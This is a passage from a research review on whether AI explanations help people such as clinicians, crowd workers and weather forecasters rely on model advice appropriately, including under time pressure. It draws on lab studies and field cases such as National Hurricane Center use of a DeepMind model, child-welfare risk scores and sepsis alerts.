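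### Why the results differ

Recent reviews also find mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) looked at four commonly studied factors: clinicians' expertise, their existing attitude to AI, whether the AI explained itself and whether it was correct. Clinicians' attitude and the AI's correctness had the most consistent effects. Only five of the reviewed studies measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together, so it is hard to trace how an explanation affects the final result.

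*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) covers 57 studies and identifies 11 in which clinicians' trust was in line with the AI's competence. Relevant explanations and signals of the AI's confidence were among the factors that helped align the two. Three of these 11 studies still found some over-reliance or a related bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

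In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence on how explanations affect clinicians’ trust. According to the summary in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, they found that clear and clinically relevant explanations can raise trust, while confusing or demanding ones can leave it unchanged or lower it.

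Much of the disagreement about performance reflects how accurate each model was compared with the people using it. In the factory, X-ray and ultrasound experiments, people who saw only the model's output did worse than the model alone, so following it more often was likely to help. With a weaker model, such as the Korean rain model at six hours ahead, an explanation that led people to follow it more often could easily make decisions worse.

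The factory experiment has the clearest evidence that an explanation helped people when the model was wrong, and its explanation pointed to something workers could see for themselves. The heart-attack explanation was harder to check, because a nurse could confirm that a condition was in the patient's history but not that it raised the risk as much as the model implied. The sepsis explanation didn't address the dose.

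Some errors in weather guidance are just as visible, such as a false echo that a forecaster can recognise on the radar. But if a hail forecast is too high because the model gives wind shear slightly too much weight, every input will look reasonable. An attribution chart will show a large contribution from wind shear, but the forecaster can't independently tell how large it should have been.

Explanations may also help less experienced people more. In a 2023 study of X-ray diagnosis by Gaube and colleagues, cited by Kraft and colleagues, explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experienced experts no significant benefit. In the study of blood products, however, senior doctors increased their reliance more than residents did when they saw explanations. The senior doctors had also given unexplained advice the least weight, so their reliance had more room to increase. Weather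 services can't assume from either result that veteran forecasters would ignore explanations or that new ones would use them well.

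## Laboratory experiments on wrong advice and limited time

Few of the studies with clinicians controlled when the model was wrong, and fewer still controlled how long people had to decide. Researchers can do both more easily with members of the public, whom they can recruit by the hundreds through crowdsourcing websites. The tasks, such as guessing a stranger's income, usually have little to do with weather, but the experimenter knows the right answers, can choose which advice will be wrong, and can set a time limit.

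### The cost of checking

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which participants read eight facts about a person from a US census, guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and then saw a model's prediction. Some also saw the model's confidence, given as the number of times out of ten it was right about similar people. Others saw a SHAP chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction. The researchers hoped that people would see a chart in which no input stood out as a sign that the prediction was unreliable.

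The chart didn't seem to help participants judge when to rely on the model. When participants disagreed with the model, those who saw its confidence switched to its answer more often when the confidence was high. Those who saw the chart, and those who saw only the prediction, switched about as often when the confidence was low as when it was high. However, only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

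Even the confidence scores did not make people's final answers more accurate, although participants had learned when to doubt the model. Participants were right about 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them, so they had no better answer to give when they doubted it.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on tasks where people and the model were about equally accurate, so the two together had a fair chance of beating either alone. Explanations made people agree with the model more often whether or not it was right, according to the summary of the study by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

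Designers can try to keep people from agreeing too readily by making them think before they accept a model's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) called this *cognitive forcing* and tested designs in which people had to give their own answer before seeing the model's, wait for the advice, or click to ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, according to *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023).

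Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested explanations using mazes like the one in Fok and Weld's verification argument, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze, but did little when the maze was already easy. On this account, people who accept a wrong answer have often decided, more or less sensibly, that checking isn't worth the effort.

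Suppose a model is wrong one time in five and each mistake means a loss of 50 units. Accepting every answer leads to an average loss of 10 units, so checking an answer can save at most 10 on average. If working out the answer from scratch takes effort equivalent to 15 units, a sensible person accepts the model's answer unchecked. If an explanation reduces the effort of checking to 4 units, she checks. An explanation that is long, vague or irrelevant doesn't reduce the effort, so she still accepts the answer unchecked.

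### Fluent arguments for wrong answers

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations written by a language model affect people's decisions. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of their 20 decisions, participants learned the right answer.

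None of the explanations changed accuracy meaningfully, but reliance rose, most clearly with the neutral explanations. The extremely persuasive version had no significant effect on reliance, perhaps because the exaggeration put people off, although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive text would raise reliance further. A developer therefore can't assume that a neutral tone prevents over-reliance.

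Accuracy stayed flat, even though following a fairly accurate model more often should raise it. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance fell on wrong predictions. Suppose a model is right in 70 of 100 cases. If an explanation makes people follow the model's correct predictions 3 percentage points more often, they gain 2.1 correct answers. If it also makes them follow the wrong predictions 7 points more often, they lose 2.1, so accuracy doesn't change. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at sensing when it was wrong, and the explanations seem to have made people worse at this.

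The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. The text appeared word by word, and the timer started only when all of it was on the screen, so the recorded delay leaves out most of the time people spent reading.

Palod and colleagues studied a harder situation, in which people can't work out the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of which were right. Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

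| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

The paper measures *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It concludes that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased false trust and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but its own figures don't support this. False trust was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation, and between 41% and 44% in the other groups. Judged by the difference in the last column, the full reasoning helped people as much as the two-sided arguments did.

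The two-sided arguments have the lowest rate of wrong answers accepted, which matters most when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. But each group had only 25 people, so each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgements and has a margin of error of about 10 points. The main text reports no significance tests. Showing a forecaster the case against a warning alongside the case for it seems sensible, but this experiment provides little more than a reason to test the idea.

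The same experiment shows that asking people whether an explanation helped can be a misleading way to evaluate it. When participants called the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers, and their judgements were right 56% of the time. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and were right 67% of the time. Participants most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although a different language model had written that argument afterwards.

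### Errors that an explanation can't expose

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, varied the format of explanations in a simulation of predictive policing. Participants chose which of four places on a map the police should patrol. They had an officer's notes, and an AI assistant then recommended a place. Depending on the group, the assistant gave no explanation, a written one, a visual one or both. The written and visual explanations contained the same information, including a confidence score, the main contributing factors and a similar past case.

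The format did not affect whether people relied on the assistant appropriately, either among 180 lay participants or among 12 retired Dutch police officers. On average, the officers chose the right place in about four of the eight rounds and the lay participants in about three. The officers who saw text and visuals together reported more trust than the others (61 versus 41 on a scale from −100 to 100), but they didn't decide any better. With only about three officers in each group, one or two unusually trusting officers could account for the difference in trust.

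The explanations may have failed simply because of how the experiment was designed. Nobody can know where the best place to patrol would have been, so the researchers decided in advance which choices would count as right, and made the assistant wrong in half of the rounds. They filled in the explanations from a template, and it isn't clear that anything in them distinguished the wrong recommendations from the right ones. If nothing did, even an ideal reader would have gained nothing from them, and we can't learn much from the experiment about explanations that do contain a clue.

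Regardless of that, twelve of the lay participants said they took the assistant's answer when an explanation was hard to follow, because checking the answer would have been too much effort. So a difficult explanation may make people rely more on the assistant without convincing them that its answer is right.

### Explanations that go unread

Participants don't always read what is on the screen, although most experiments assume they do. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found this by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, where participants predicted whether university students would drop out. They gave a first answer, saw a model's suggestion and then gave a final answer. To catch people who weren't paying attention, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one of the explanations. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention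 test, 87% missed it.

These participants weren't careless in general. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the model's suggestions, and those who answered quickly did about as well as those who took longer. But the hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the model's suggestion matched every participant's first answer, so they had little reason to read on. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on their final answer when the suggestion matched their first answer as when it didn't.

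This habit saves time and is usually harmless, since two sources that agree are more likely to be right. It fails when both are wrong. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a study of pathologists' work, calls this false confirmation, in which a mistaken output from the AI reinforces a person's mistaken opinion. An explanation might reveal the error, but people are least likely to look at it when the AI agrees with them. The two rates for appropriate reliance don't measure false confirmation, because they leave out every case where the person and the model start with the same answer.

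Spillner and colleagues also compared the same feature attributions shown as highlighting in the data table, as a bar chart and as text. People took 1.9 times as long over their final answer with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. When the model's answer differed from theirs, the odds that they switched to it were about 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, though the margin of error runs from 2 to 22.

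The extra switching was not very selective. Participants with no previous experience of AI who read the text switched to the model's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. For those with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%, a wider gap but no wider than the average for the whole experiment. The researchers found these results in exploratory analysis after their original plan had failed. They also tested the text and the chart in a later round with a different model, so the format may not account for all of the difference.

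### How a deadline changes the use of an explanation

None of this required a time limit. Now suppose a forecaster has 40 seconds for a storm. She needs 25 seconds to study the radar, 10 to read an explanation and 15 to compare the two, which is 50 seconds in total, so she has to leave something out.

She may leave out the comparison. She has then read a plausible account of why hail is likely but hasn't tested it, and the account's plausibility gives her a reason to accept the forecast. If she skips the radar instead, she has nothing to test the explanation against, and the result is much the same. Or she may skip the explanation and decide as she would have without it, though seeing that there is one may reassure her that the forecast has good reasons behind it.

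The earlier calculation leads to the same conclusion. A deadline makes each second of attention more valuable. If that value triples, the check takes up attention worth 12 units instead of 4, which is more than the 10 it could save. The same explanation is then no longer worth using as a check.

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested explanations and deadlines together. They asked 302 participants to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that gave wrong advice half the time. One group saw no explanations, another saw the important words highlighted, and a third saw a written explanation from ChatGPT. Everyone worked under three incentives: a bonus for each right answer, the same bonus with a larger deduction for each wrong answer, and a bonus only for right answers within 30 seconds.

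Without a deadline, people given written explanations adopted more of the correct advice and resisted more of the wrong advice than people without explanations. With the deadline, both rates fell significantly and the advantage disappeared. The highlighting, which hadn't helped much without a deadline, also worked less well with one. It sometimes marked uninformative words like "is".

People didn't run out of time when the limit was 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 when there was no limit, so many of them hurried more than they needed to. One participant reported relying on the AI's decision in the timed cases but looking for typos and missing punctuation in the others. The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer, but they did no better overall.

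It is surprising that the written explanations helped, because ChatGPT had no access to the workings of the classifier that gave the advice. The researchers told it which answer to justify, and it could have justified either. Perhaps its arguments for wrong answers were often weaker, and people could tell when they had time to think. If so, a deadline would remove that benefit first, because judging the strength of an argument takes longer than noticing that there is one.

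Swaroop and colleagues studied when to show people an AI's advice. Their participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens by following a set of rules. The AI recommended a medicine and named an intermediate symptom that led to the recommendation. Some participants saw this advice from the start, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. When participants were under time pressure, an on-screen timer showed a recommended time of 60 seconds per patient.

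In the first experiment, participants worked both with and without the timer, and over-reliance was not significantly higher under time pressure. But people who had already worked with the timer kept hurrying after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare. A forecaster might likewise keep skimming after the busiest hour of a shift.

The second experiment therefore had each of its 316 participants work either with or without the timer throughout. When participants saw the advice first, time pressure significantly increased over-reliance. It also made them faster than participants who had to answer before seeing the advice, while accuracy was similar in all the groups with AI help. Relying on the AI was thus reasonable on average for people in a hurry, even though they accepted more of its mistakes. Because every recommendation came with an explanation, the experiment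 can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

The alien task also shows a weakness of quick checks. In about a fifth of cases, the recommended medicine would work but a better one existed. A participant who checked the explanation against the rules would find no error and could easily stop without looking for a better medicine. Similarly, a forecaster might confirm that a storm has the strong wind shear listed in an explanation but never ask what the explanation left out.

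*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to make the final decision. People followed the AI's suggestions more when they had longer for the final decision, so a deadline doesn't always push people towards the model. The effect of study time depended on the task.

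These results are consistent with each other if people in a hurry fall back on whatever answer they already have. Participants in Cao and colleagues' experiment tended to stick to their own first answers, and a short final stage gave them little chance to reconsider. Some of Swaroop and colleagues' participants saw the advice first, so the answer they already had was the model's.

A recent experiment in pathology fits this account less well. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an average weight of advice of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, among 28 participants. That measure compares a final estimate with one made without the AI, so these participants already had their own answers and still moved slightly further towards the advice when rushed. The difference would rarely change a decision. Someone who began at 20% and saw advice of 60% would end at about 39% without time pressure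 and 42% with it.

### Explanations against outcomes

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations of a model's predictions with outcome feedback, which tells people whether a prediction came true, in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants estimated the chance that a couple who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They later went through the same couples again with a model's estimate beside each one. Some saw a chart of the inputs that mattered for that couple, and others a chart of the inputs that mattered to the model in general. Half of the groups also learned after each case what the couple had decided.

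Outcome feedback increased the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts increased it by roughly half as much or less, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant. The local and global charts did about equally well. If a developer only wants people to use a model more, showing them how its predictions turn out seems to work better than explaining the predictions.

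Using the model more did not make people much more accurate. Feedback reduced their errors significantly in one experiment but not in the other, and the charts had no detectable effect in either. Feedback also made people more erratic, which partly explains the small gain in accuracy. They moved past the model's estimate (for example, from 40% to 80% when the model gave 60%) in 21% of cases with feedback, compared with about 8% without it. Moves in the opposite direction from the advice rose from about 3% to 7%, and were more likely after a participant had followed the model and done worse as a result.

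People were in effect judging the model by single outcomes, as the forecaster in the TORP trial may have done after one missed tornado. Participants in the dating experiments saw only 12 outcomes with the model's estimates, far too few to judge a set of probabilities. The experiments didn't test a summary of the model's record over hundreds of cases.

Researchers in business forecasting studied how people use computer forecasts well before the current interest in XAI. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, includes sections by Paul Goodwin on how people adjust such forecasts and by Dilek Önkal on trust in them. In *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) attached written explanations to forecasts and varied how long and how confident the explanations were. People accepted the forecasts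 more when the explanations were long and sounded confident. An explanation's length and confident tone don't make the forecast more likely to be right, and a language model can produce both on request.

### From volunteers to forecasters

Nearly all of these participants were doing an unfamiliar task for a few dollars. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared such people with a trained group in *AI Knows Best?*. They asked 47 tutors and 48 crowd workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Some participants saw no AI output. Others saw the verdict of a version of GPT-4 that was right 80% of the time, either alone or with written reasoning, highlighted phrases or both.

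The explanations took extra time but didn't significantly improve accuracy for either group. Tutors spent about 6 seconds on each case with the verdict alone and about 10 with written reasoning. The written reasoning also increased over-reliance, which Chen and colleagues measured as the share of the AI's errors that the participant also made. Tutors made 52% of those errors even when they couldn't see the AI's answer, because the same cases were hard for them. The share rose to 66% with the verdict alone and 75% with written reasoning. For crowd workers, the corresponding figures were 54%, 76% and 80%.

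So training gave the tutors some protection from wrong advice, but they also overrode more correct advice, and their overall accuracy was 71%, against 75% for the crowd workers. Without the AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the crowd workers, so they had the confidence of experts on a task where their training gave them no advantage. The result therefore doesn't show that expertise is a handicap. Weather forecasters do have an advantage with storms, for instance in recognising a false radar echo.

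The way people ration their attention is more likely to carry over to experts. Forecasters at the testbed also left explanations unopened and complained of information overload, and they had more to read and less time than most of these volunteers. If anything, an experienced forecaster should be quicker to decide that an explanation isn't worth reading.

The error rates in these experiments probably won't match those in real forecasting. In several of the experiments, half of the advice was wrong, which gave participants good reason to be on guard. In the earlier calculation, it was worth using 4 units to check the model because it was wrong one time in five. If it were wrong one time in 50, a perfect check would save only 1 unit on average, and checking would no longer be worthwhile. But missing a tornado is much worse than misjudging a hotel review. If each mistake meant losing 1,000 units,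 checking would be worth up to 20 units even with the better model. We can't determine from laboratory results which of these differences matters more on a real shift.

Swaroop and colleagues found that time pressure increased over-reliance when the advice came first, as it usually does for forecasters. A weather service could ask forecasters to record their own judgement first, but that would take longer. In the first alien experiment, participants under time pressure took 56 seconds per case when they had to answer before seeing the advice and 39 seconds when the advice came first, with similar accuracy. An extra 17 seconds for every storm would be hard to justify on a busy afternoon, but it might be worthwhile for the few storms where the model's probability is close to the forecaster's threshold for a warning, because a small change in her judgement could change whether she issues one.

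## Explanations and track records in systems already in use

When experts use a model in their work, its errors have consequences, and they see it succeed and fail over many cases. Hurricane forecasting is a good setting for studying how they respond. Every six hours, specialists at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecast each active storm's position and peak wind up to five days ahead, and officials use those forecasts to decide whether to evacuate a coast. The center began using AI models in this work in late June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. The most influential has been Google DeepMind's, which was trained on decades of global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms.

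### What the hurricane forecasters saw

*How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones* (Meares, 2025) describes a Google display that mapped the model's predicted tracks and wind speeds next to those of the models the forecasters already used. After one forecaster pointed out that much of her work concerns storms that haven't formed yet, the developers added an "expert mode" with small circles on the map, each standing for about a 2% chance that a cyclone would form.

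The 2% is one forecast out of 50, because in 2025 the model produced 50 at a time, each with slightly different random changes. Forecasters can treat close agreement among the 50 as a sign of confidence. Five days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the model gave it an 80% chance of making landfall there as a Category 5 hurricane, the highest category, according to Google DeepMind's *AI breakthrough* (2026).

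So the forecasters had one kind of explanation, an indication of when to rely on the model, but nothing like a heatmap or SHAP chart to show why it predicted a particular track. In an interview for *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025), James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, called such models "kind of a black box" and considered this one harder to use than the physical models. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher in Miami, said that not knowing why the model is right makes meteorologists "a little uncomfortable".

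The developers can't fully explain the model's accuracy in predicting hurricane strength either. The model works with data on a grid of 28 km squares, much coarser than specialists thought necessary for this task. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) calls its accuracy at that resolution an open research question.

### Why they followed it anyway

In October 2026, many of the physical models predicted that a developing storm, later named Isaias, would move towards Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted that it would reach the Florida Panhandle. From the first advisory, the center's forecasters stayed close to DeepMind's forecast and predicted a Category 2 hurricane. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, as a Category 2.

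While the storm was still at sea, the center's director, Michael Brennan, gave his reasons for relying on AI in KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. The model had done well the season before and on many Pacific storms that year. Forecasts from the AI models were also changing less from one run to the next than those from the physical models. And the center knew the model's training data, because it had helped Google train the model on the center's own reconstructions of past storms. These reasons don't explain why the model forecast that Isaias would reach Florida.

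The track record is the strongest of these reasons. Consistency is weaker, since a model can be consistently wrong. A month earlier, as Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, forecasters who trusted only consistent models would have discounted the most accurate one. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's track for Lowell shifted erratically but had substantially lower errors than any rival's.

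Knowing what data a model was trained on is a modest kind of global explanation, and it seems to have been useful. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European Centre's AI model predicted hurricane tracks very well in 2025 but showed basically no skill at predicting strength. Brennan attributes that weakness in earlier AI models to training on large-scale data that wasn't specific to hurricanes. The weakness was found through verification, and knowing about the training data gave a reason to expect it in other models built the same way.

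Forecasters had less experience to draw on with Melissa, because DeepMind's model had been in use for about four months. They predicted that the storm would reach Category 5 while it was still a Category 1, which the center had never done before. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin's *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* credits AI ensembles and better regional physical models with giving forecasters the confidence to make bolder predictions of strength. Brennan also mentions bold forecasts for Helene and Milton in 2024, before the center used AI models in operations, so DeepMind's model probably strengthened a habit that forecasters were already forming.

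Wallace Hogsett, the National Hurricane Center's science and operations officer, says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that staff tested AI tools before using them for operational decisions, and spent 2024 and 2025 learning about them and "building trust". The center has adopted the tools, although research to help forecasters understand why a model gives its answer is still under way.

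The people vouching for the model helped to develop it. Hogsett, three other members of the center's staff and Franklin, who now works at a research institute, co-wrote *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026). But the center also publishes its own forecast errors beside the model's, and the center's are sometimes larger.

### Did they follow it enough?

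The hurricane center scores the models' own forecasts alongside its forecasters' every year, unlike the researchers in the 2022 testbed experiment. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts for 2025 with those from the versions of the models that were available in time to use. The table gives track errors in nautical miles and wind errors in knots.

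| Average error in 2025 | 24 hours ahead | 72 hours ahead | 120 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track: official | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic track: DeepMind | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track: official | 27.3 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific track: DeepMind | 27.5 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind: official | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 |
| Atlantic wind: DeepMind | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 |
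| Eastern Pacific wind: official | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Eastern Pacific wind: DeepMind | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |

If forecasters had copied DeepMind's track, they would have cut their three-day track error in the Atlantic by 18% and their five-day track error in the eastern Pacific by 22%. Hogsett asks people to focus on the official forecast because it is more skillful than any individual model over many storms, but this wasn't true of track forecasts in 2025.

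Copying the model's wind forecasts would have been a mistake, at least in the Pacific. In the Atlantic, forecasters also predicted rapid intensification (a rise in a storm's winds of at least 35 mph in a day) better than every model, including DeepMind's. According to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, the official wind forecasts for Melissa beat all the models up to four days ahead. Forecasters couldn't have done that by only following the model; they combined it with other evidence, such as aircraft measurements from inside the storm.

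The track forecasts are weak evidence of under-reliance, because the forecasters didn't have the season's results during the season and the Atlantic figures come from at most 11 storms. The center also changes its forecasts gradually, accepting some extra error, because an evacuation is hard to plan around a track that swings back and forth every six hours. With Lowell, the official track moved steadily east while DeepMind's jumped. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner, even though DeepMind's average error was lower.

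In Murphy's terms, the forecasters were giving up some quality for value. That may well be right, but the error tables can't confirm it, because they measure distances and wind speeds. Finding out how much steadiness helps officials would require comparing the decisions they make with a steady forecast and with a more accurate one that changes more between updates.

The gap in track accuracy hasn't closed with experience. In 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of the weighted averages of models that its forecasters consult. Through 6 September, DeepMind's five-day track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% better than the official ones. The Atlantic had no hurricane until October that year, so these figures come largely from the Pacific, where DeepMind had already done best in 2025.

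A track record shows how good a model is on average, but a forecaster needs to know whether to follow it for a particular storm. Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) reports Brennan as saying that DeepMind's model was excellent on Isaias's track but did poorly on that of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific. An explanation that distinguished such cases in advance would be valuable. So far, forecasters have had to rely on the spread of the model's forecasts, comparison with other models and their own reading of the storm.

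### A record of a model that no longer exists

A good track record also goes out of date when developers replace the model. Physical models are updated at most once a year, while AI models can change within months or weeks. Google DeepMind increased the number of forecasts its model produces at a time from 50 in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026, and was running a newer version by that September. Forecasters who learned how the 2025 version behaved can't be sure that the next one behaves the same way. ProbSevere's users had the same problem when the best warning threshold dropped between versions.

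Developers can quickly rebuild a track record by running the new version on old storms, but only on storms that weren't in its training data. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues chose 2024 for the 122 forecasts in their comparison of weather models because the training data for many AI models run through 2022. One forecast every three days catches few tropical cyclones, so they also asked for daily forecasts to study those, though a year still contains few storms like Melissa.

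### Wrong scores in child-welfare screening

Unlike hurricane forecasters, who can compare a model with a dozen others, child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a score from only one model. When someone phones to report possible abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, the model has given the worker a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records.

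For a time, a technical fault led to errors in some of the model's inputs, so some of the scores shown to workers were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

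They managed this without an explanation of the score, probably because they had other evidence. They had heard the caller's allegations, which the model didn't use, and could look up the family's history themselves. A low score would stand out if the call was alarming, much as a false echo stands out to a forecaster who looks at the radar.

This is some of the best field evidence that experts can catch a model's errors, because the errors came from a real fault rather than a staged test. But the fault didn't affect families at random, and the corrected score is still only a prediction, so a worker who departed from a wrong score didn't necessarily make the right decision about the child.

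In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with child-welfare screeners to design explanations of a model's scores. The screeners' difficulties included distrust of the model and not knowing how to resolve disagreements between its score and their own judgment. Of the methods the researchers considered, the most promising was local feature attribution, which lists how much each factor in a case raised or lowered the score. They tested the resulting tool with 12 non-experts and then 13 experts, and used the feedback to write advice for designers.

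That is a better reception than heatmaps got from the Korean forecasters, perhaps because a screener can understand "previous referrals" more easily than a patch of radar image. An attribution could also have exposed the Allegheny fault directly, if it had listed an input the worker knew to be false. But the *Sibyl* studies tested a prototype outside live calls, so they can't show how many wrong scores workers would have caught in practice. The field study can't show this either, because it involved real errors but no explanations.

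### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals have used machine-learning alerts for sepsis on a much larger scale. One such system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), monitors patients' records and asks a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) covers its use in five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to respond to the next one.

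In interviews, clinicians described the system as a partner to their own judgement and did not expect it to replace that judgement. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* that clinicians can come to trust such a system without a deep understanding of machine learning, through experience with it, evidence that it has been validated, and the endorsement of experts they respect. The hurricane forecasters' reasons were very similar. The developers of Sepsis Watch, another hospital's alert, similarly argue in *The Human Body Is a Black Box* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) for respecting clinicians' discretion and setting up regular feedback instead of depending on interpretability alone.

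Trust built this way is justified only to the extent that the model has been validated. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used commercial sepsis model at one university hospital. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and it performed substantially worse than its developer had reported. Weather services check their forecasts routinely, but a hospital has to decide to do so.

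Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) found that the in-hospital death rate among patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours, after adjusting for how ill the patients were (*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*). But the study didn't randomly assign clinicians to confirm alerts promptly. A prompt response may be a sign of an attentive team or a quieter ward, either of which could help the patient anyway. The study also doesn't show whether explanations helped, because it didn't compare alerts with and without them.

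Sepsis alerts are also harder to check than hurricane forecasts, because a doctor who acts on an alert may prevent the outcome it predicted. An evacuation doesn't change a hurricane's path, so forecasters can still compare that path with the predicted one. With sepsis, better treatment makes the alert look less accurate. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would go into shock without early treatment, and treatment prevents shock in half of those 40. The hospital will record only 20 cases of shock, so the alert will look half as accurate as it was.

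In child welfare, acting on a prediction can instead make it appear correct. The Allegheny model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and an investigation makes removal more likely. A high score that leads to an investigation may therefore help cause the removal that seems to confirm it. For predictions like these, a raw track record can mislead the people who rely on it, and knowing how the model reached its prediction may matter more than it does for weather forecasts.

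### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires some explainability, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, describe known circumstances in which it may cause harm, and cover any features that help explain its output. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and override it.

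Much of the required information is closer to verification results and known failure modes than to heatmaps. A provider could meet a good part of the requirement with the kind of information that the National Weather Service forecasters called essential.

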